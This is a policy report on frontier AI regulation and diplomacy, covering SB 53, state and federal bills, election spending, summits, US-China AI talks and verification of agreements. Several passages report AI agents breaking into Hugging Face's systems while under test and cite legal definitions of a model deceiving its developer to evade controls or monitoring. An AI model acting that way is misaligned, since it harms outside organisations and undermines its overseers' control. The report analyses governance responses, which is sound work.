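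The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it makes their promises binding. In the month after the law took effect, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. The record contains no evidence that legal risk influenced the change, but lawyers reviewing a framework now have grounds to prefer "may consider" to "will".

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the reporting works because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the law's main value is the evidence it will produce for later rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, also co-led Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic, and another co-writer has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.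 Despite these ties, the study concludes that California must do more to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

### The law's first tests

In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog that also tracked the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable at hacking, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the watchdog believed OpenAI's own framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own rules, since OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous wording and was the first to interpret it.

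The Hugging Face attack in July was a larger test. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

1. Someone gets hold of a model's weights or alters them without permission, and a person dies or is hurt.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single event.
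3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

About 700 agents broke into another company's systems, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category could plausibly have applied, and the state would have had to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this had materially increased the danger of a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that officials decided the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. His argument has merit, because that bill would have counted a model's unrequested actions as an incident if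 they demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

OpenAI had disclosed the attack even though the law did not require it to. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier raised concerns about. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security. The July attack closely fits that description, so the amendment would cover a similar one. The proposal might require little extra work from OpenAI, which had already promised to improve its own monitoring.

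State lawyers turned to older laws. A group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His claims rest on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

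Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that its public assurances about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

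No court has ruled on the allegations, but the case shows that a state can sue an AI company over its safety promises without an AI law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. A reporting law with a lower threshold would have given the state some of those answers automatically.

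### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

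Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
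| Main target | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report incidents | Similar to California's, with audits added |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

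New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The two states' fines for a first violation are similar.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk". The developer must test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $4.6 billion, 3% is $138 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

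A Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the European Commission in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. It therefore comes closer than SB 53 to covering an attack like July's, though the Act applies only to models on the European market and one of the two models involved was an unreleased OpenAI model.

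The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The four months since then are too short to judge how firmly it will enforce those duties.

### Who can claim credit for a law

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action have the best claim to credit for SB 53, because the official record names them as its sponsors. Two of them have a stronger claim because they also sponsored SB 1047. Newsom's veto of that bill led him to appoint the experts whose report became the basis of SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund can claim a share of the credit because it also sponsored SB 1047, although it did not sponsor SB 53. Each of these steps is dated and documented, which is unusually good evidence of influence.

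Anthropic's claim to credit is less certain. Amodei says the company helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the final amendments and less than a week before the last votes. An endorsement from a company the bill would regulate may well have reassured wavering legislators and the governor. But it came too late to shape the bill's terms, so Anthropic could have influenced those only by negotiating in private.

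Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois, which its supporters can cite as another achievement. New York's legislature had passed its own, stricter bill first, though, so California's example helped the state settle on a weaker law, which may have been the only kind Hochul would sign.

Getting a law passed shows that its supporters found wording a majority and a governor would accept, but not that the law changed anyone's behaviour. SB 53's sponsors told senators that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was a good argument for passing it, but it also implies that the law changed little at first for companies that already had a framework. Its effect should be greatest later, if a company wants to abandon a practice the law requires.

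### Congress and the fight over preemption

Preemption means overriding state laws with a federal one. Industry groups want it because a company that sells across the country may otherwise have to follow many sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an opponent of SB 53, argued at a December panel that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The case for preemption is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state laws are similar and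 cover only a handful of companies.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states acted because Congress had not. He accepts federal rules for catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI."

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed that federal policy already overrides some state laws.

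No president or agency can cancel a state law, according to Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that has opposed each of these moves. But pressure may work without a legal victory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. The governor had had doubts about the law since he signed it, so the suits may only have hastened the change.

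The most developed federal bill began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of frontier developers every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

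The two representatives then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The act has several tiers of requirements. All "large" developers would need yearly audits of whether they follow their own frameworks. "Very large" ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed body to judge whether the framework is good enough, a question California's law leaves out. The Commerce Department would license these bodies and could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

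Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this model of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier. OpenAI's lobbyists supported parts of it, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X. Amuse on X also warns that if only a few verifiers qualify, new companies could wait months for an assessment, which would have much the same effect as a ban. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants government reviewers instead of private ones.

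*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act or its companion bills by mid-September. The midterm elections then changed the Act's prospects. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach lawyers call a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might proceed without him. A floor would protect Illinois's audits, but courts would have to decide which of two different laws is stricter. Companies would also still face several sets of rules, which they wanted preemption to end.

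On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would write into law a demand that campaign groups had been making for a year. To enforce a permanent ban, inspectors would need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply before anyone had built one, but researchers do not agree even on a definition of AGI.

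Anthropic published the other proposal, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. It compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the others. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws until then because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had resolved that uncertainty.

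The June plan gave the government power only over a model's release. Weeks later, models attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested. Amodei's November principles extended that power to training and internal use, which suggests that incidents were changing policy proposals faster than Congress could consider them.

### Election money

Leading the Future, a fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, supports a single light federal framework in place of state rules. Public First, which receives money from Anthropic and Amodei, supports stricter regulation. Both worked mainly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

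| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. The fund often lost when it took risks. It spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, who lost. A watchdog alleges that the fund broke disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new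 companies in Delaware.

The fund's best-known success was the June defeat of Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as the fund on his side, so money alone cannot have decided the race. The victory may also have harmed the fund and its backers. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

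Public First can point to the House wins of Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But both men might have won without the money, since 2026 was a very good year for Democrats and two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

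Each side says it speaks for the public interest. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, wants the country to lead the world by "embracing innovation" while protecting workers and families. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First's backers are in the AI industry too, and a company that already employs large safety teams could meet strict rules more easily than most of its rivals.

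Donations do not guarantee votes in Congress either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. The group's money may be more effective at blocking bills than passing them, since a law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as the group's spokesman pointed out after the election. Democrats will hold 56 seats, so a federal AI law would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

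## Talks and agreements between governments

California has little power over a developer in Beijing, so governments have also tried to reach agreements with each other. Most of the evidence about these efforts consists of declarations, fact sheets and the accounts each side publishes after a meeting. These show what a government was willing to accept in public at the time, but not what leaders said in private or whether anyone acted afterwards. Wording that both sides published is good evidence of an agreement, wording from only one side is weaker evidence, and a minister's spoken summary is weaker still.

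Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, studied 71 documents that the G20 group of large economies issued between 2016 and 2024, and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in the passages on AI. Turobov sees this as evidence that states can keep AI governance separate from their other disputes. But friendly wording alone proves little, since it stayed the same after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022.

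### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | China missed the second day | A regular scientific report; government testing of models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | No shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The US and the UK | No new duties for developers |
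| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power | Voluntary projects, mostly on access to AI |

The Bletchley Declaration encouraged developers of frontier AI to be open and accountable, according to Context's *Britain's AI Summit*. The summit's side agreements had more effect. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together to test models before release, and that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair an international report on AI science. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that China was absent from the second day, which Britain reserved for countries "with shared values".

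Both side agreements lasted. Britain's new institute went on to test models before launch, and Bengio's group published its second full report in February 2026. The agreements probably survived partly because neither depended on the consent of a rival state.

At the Seoul summit, ministers promised to work with companies to propose, in time for the Paris summit, thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Governments agreed on no thresholds in Paris, and each company still sets its own under the separate promises companies made at Seoul.

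The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. The United States then signed the New Delhi declaration, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits, so signing it committed the United States to little. The summits attracted more signatures as governments had to commit to less, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress.

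### The network of national institutes

Governments with AI safety institutes agreed at the Seoul summit to link them. Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members started by comparing testing methods, because if two institutes got different results for the same model, neither result would be much use as the basis for an agreement.

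In the first trial, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later trials tested models in ten languages and tested AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The trials are useful groundwork for verification, but the members had no power over a model that did badly, and the models in the first two trials were already public.

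In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name fits the work better, but it also reflects the US government's change of priorities. The American institute now has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China isn't a member, and in February 2025 it presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

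### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence for governments but does not prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military AI. The resolution scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The agreement weakened once governments had to appoint the panel's members. When the General Assembly approved them in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The UN can give countries without frontier companies a voice and a shared account of the risks, but the United States, which hosts most of those companies, rejects its role.

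In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and on a way to enforce those limits. With less than four weeks left, no such agreement exists. In September 2026, industry leaders and members of Congress made a narrower request, urging President Trump to seek a safety framework during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

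### Unofficial talks between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, is the best-known Track II channel on advanced AI. Its meetings have brought together Western scientists such as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell with Chinese figures such as Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Participants attend as individuals, but several Chinese members advise their government or run state-backed institutes.

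The participants publish a statement after each meeting:

- Near Oxford in October 2023, they asked governments to register the most powerful models and to require independent audits.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines on AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its developers, or helps with weapons or serious cyberattacks.
- In Venice in September 2024, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to pay for research on verification.
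- In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and for red lines that states could verify.

The scientists wrote in Beijing that no AI should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, ministers at Seoul listed "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks. The similar wording makes some influence plausible, but "autonomous replication and adaptation" was already a technical term among the American evaluators who became METR, and British officials who knew their work helped to prepare the summit. China didn't sign the Seoul statement, so only one side of the dialogue accepted it.

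China called for AI to remain "always" under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the first of these dialogues published anything. Xi's appeals in 2026 to keep AI under human control therefore also don't show that the dialogues influenced China's position, even though they resemble the Shanghai statement, whose title includes "human control".

Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation in Beijing, works more directly on company practice. In July 2025, it and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. This is a clearer result than a shared phrase, because a Chinese developer endorsed a method much like those in Western frameworks. But the framework doesn't bind China's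 private companies.

Unofficial talks also continued when official ones stopped, including for more than a year after the change of American president in January 2025. Continuing through such gaps may be their most useful function, though it is hard to show that any later agreement depended on it.

### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch. The talks did not continue under the next US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

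In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary matched the American statement on this point. The agreement is narrow and probably demanded little, since neither state is known to have wanted AI to launch its missiles, and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance.

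Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI in May 2026 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators believed the US wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, and noted that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

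Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations helps because the negotiators were already in their eighth round and had reason to keep meeting. But it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and both governments then published lists of results. The table compares those lists with what each side reported after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

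| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: regular talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, with the next exchange in November |
| September: incidents | A channel for communicating about incidents | The same |
| September: terminology | Both sides will use "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |
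| November: human control | Humans must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (spoken, by the treasury secretary) | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control; no mention of military use |
| November: rules | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (spoken, by Trump) | More communication and coordination on safety risks; no mention of regulations |

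The September entries come from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The November entries come from Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026) and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

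The dialogue and the incident channel are the firmest results, because both governments put them in writing in nearly the same words. The military understanding is much less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on television the next day, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second rule would allow AI to make many smaller decisions alone. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

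The incident channel could matter if an AI system built in one country attacked computers in the other, because a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness depends on its staff and on how much each government cares about it. Experience with military hotlines supports him, since China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

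Governments can share only what they know. California's reporting law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July, so if OpenAI had not disclosed it, the US government might have had nothing to tell China about it.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That would go further than anything in the September lists. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions neither such an exchange nor the dialogue session due that month.

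The leaders' statements about limits on AI conflict. Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and a US official told the Los Angeles Times that the remark reflected growing concern in China. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)), but after returning he talked of working with Xi on "reasonable regulations". An adviser could cite Trump's remarks in support of almost any policy, so they are weak evidence of American intentions.

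China has consistently supported safety in general terms, but it has not accepted pacing. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". To Beijing, this looks like an offer to slow down together while the United States keeps the better chips, which helps explain the Global Times' hostile response to his plan. In November he welcomed the incident channel, but the chip dispute was getting worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

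Amodei's defenders can answer that a large lead lets American companies slow down without being overtaken, and that China would have little reason to negotiate if it were level with the United States. Pressure could instead push China out of reach of any agreement. Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy because they were building their own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks they are many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose its leverage and much of its knowledge of how much computing power China has.

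### What nuclear arms control proves

Advocates of an AI treaty often cite nuclear weapons as proof that rivals can agree on a dangerous technology. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Hassabis, has proposed an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the same treaty to argue the opposite. The treaty recognised five nuclear states, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. On this view, American protection did more than the treaty to stop allies such as Japan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons, and Washington cannot offer similar protection against cyberattacks, which are already common.

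Four countries with nuclear weapons are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. This shows that a dangerous weapon can spread slowly for decades, with the treaty as one of several causes. It doesn't prove that the treaty worked, since countries that wanted the bomb had reason not to sign.

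The Free Beacon's objection about cyberattacks is strongest against proposals to stop hacking tools from spreading, because anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. Chinese hackers have already used such a model against Taiwanese government websites. The objection is weaker against pacing, which would restrain the few companies able to train the next frontier model.

Pacing has more in common with the agreements between Washington and Moscow, which limited weapons that both sides already had. Under a 1987 treaty the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch. The New START treaty of 2010 capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 on each side and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Hostile states can therefore make agreements and verify compliance. But Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired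 in February 2026 without a successor.

The record with China is less encouraging. American and Chinese officials briefly resumed nuclear arms talks in late 2023, but these stalled. China then had about 500 operational warheads by American estimates, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. A country that far behind has little to gain from a freeze. Trump asked again for three-way talks with China and Russia in September 2026, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but Xinhua's list of eight agreed results doesn't mention such talks. China is also behind on AI chips, so equal limits on those might look just as unfair to it.

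In 2018, Duettmann and colleagues called nuclear coordination an "imperfect precedent" and suggested studying how people flagged dangerous trends and intervened in crises. They also warned that Western and Chinese negotiators might mean different things by "good" AI, and recommended finding goals that do not depend on Western ideas of individual rights. "Human control" is such a goal, which may be why both governments can accept it so easily, though it does not specify which humans are in control, or of what.

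### What it would take to verify an agreement

AI is harder to inspect than missiles because the same chips can train a dangerous model, run a harmless chatbot or forecast the weather.

| What verification needs | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A list of advanced chips and their owners | Export licences and sales records for some chips | A register that both countries share, and coverage of chips made in China |
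| A way to notice large training runs | Satellite images of data centres and estimates of their power use | Evidence of what the chips inside are doing |
| A way to check what a run produced | Research proposals and early prototypes | A tested system that both countries trust |
| Access to unreleased models | Government testers, and outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Any comparable access for inspectors from a rival state |
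| Reports of incidents | The planned channel between the US and China | Public rules on what to report and who responds |
| Consequences for cheating | Each country's own sanctions and export controls | An agreed way to judge violations |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine the records of a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspecting any of those 20,000 chips would reveal the run, inspectors who check 20 chips at random have about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of missing it. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, that chance rises to 82%, and inspectors need to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of catching it.

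Sampling therefore takes little effort if the records are accurate and the register of chips is complete. No number of checks will find a run on unregistered chips, so the register is the most important part of the system. It is also the part that the chip dispute makes hardest to build.

A ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to check than a rule like Anthropic's, which keeps a new model out of research on its successors for 14 days. Large runs would leave physical traces, whereas inspectors would need the company's internal records to see how staff use an existing model. Any system based on counting chips would also become weaker if AI progress depended less on enormous training runs. An agreement to alert each other to incidents needs the least verification, which helps to explain why the two governments reached it first.

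### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use the role to seek one global set of AI principles and standards, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction.

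10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third resemble steps that some companies and states have already taken, so they are the easiest to turn into standards. The first is a goal that no one yet knows how to guarantee. The AI Security Institute told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

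Britain has some advantages as a host. Its institute coordinates the network, has tested many frontier models, and will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December. The G20 also includes the United States, China and Russia. But its 2019 AI principles were non-binding, and it normally decides by consensus. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Other members could adopt a text without him, as they did at the 2025 summit that the United States boycotted, but that text would not include the country with most of the leading developers.

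The timetable is another difficulty. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Amodei warned in September 2026 of a takeover of the internet, which could happen before then. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the summit, and wants work on the agreement to begin as soon as Britain's G20 presidency starts.

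## Public campaigns, opinion polls and persuasion experiments

Most of the governments in these talks answer to voters, so several groups take the case for stopping or slowing AI directly to the public and to individual legislators. Signatures, supportive politicians, marchers and poll answers are easy to count, but evidence that a campaign changed minds or slowed a developer is much harder to find.

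### What the campaign groups want

| Group | Demand | Main method | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters, polls, advertising, grades for companies | Large, thanks mainly to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum |
| ControlAI | National bans on superintelligence, then an international agreement | Private briefings for legislators | Fewer than 15 staff in 2025 |
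| PauseAI | A worldwide pause on training the most powerful models | Protests, local groups, letters to politicians | A few paid staff and many volunteers |
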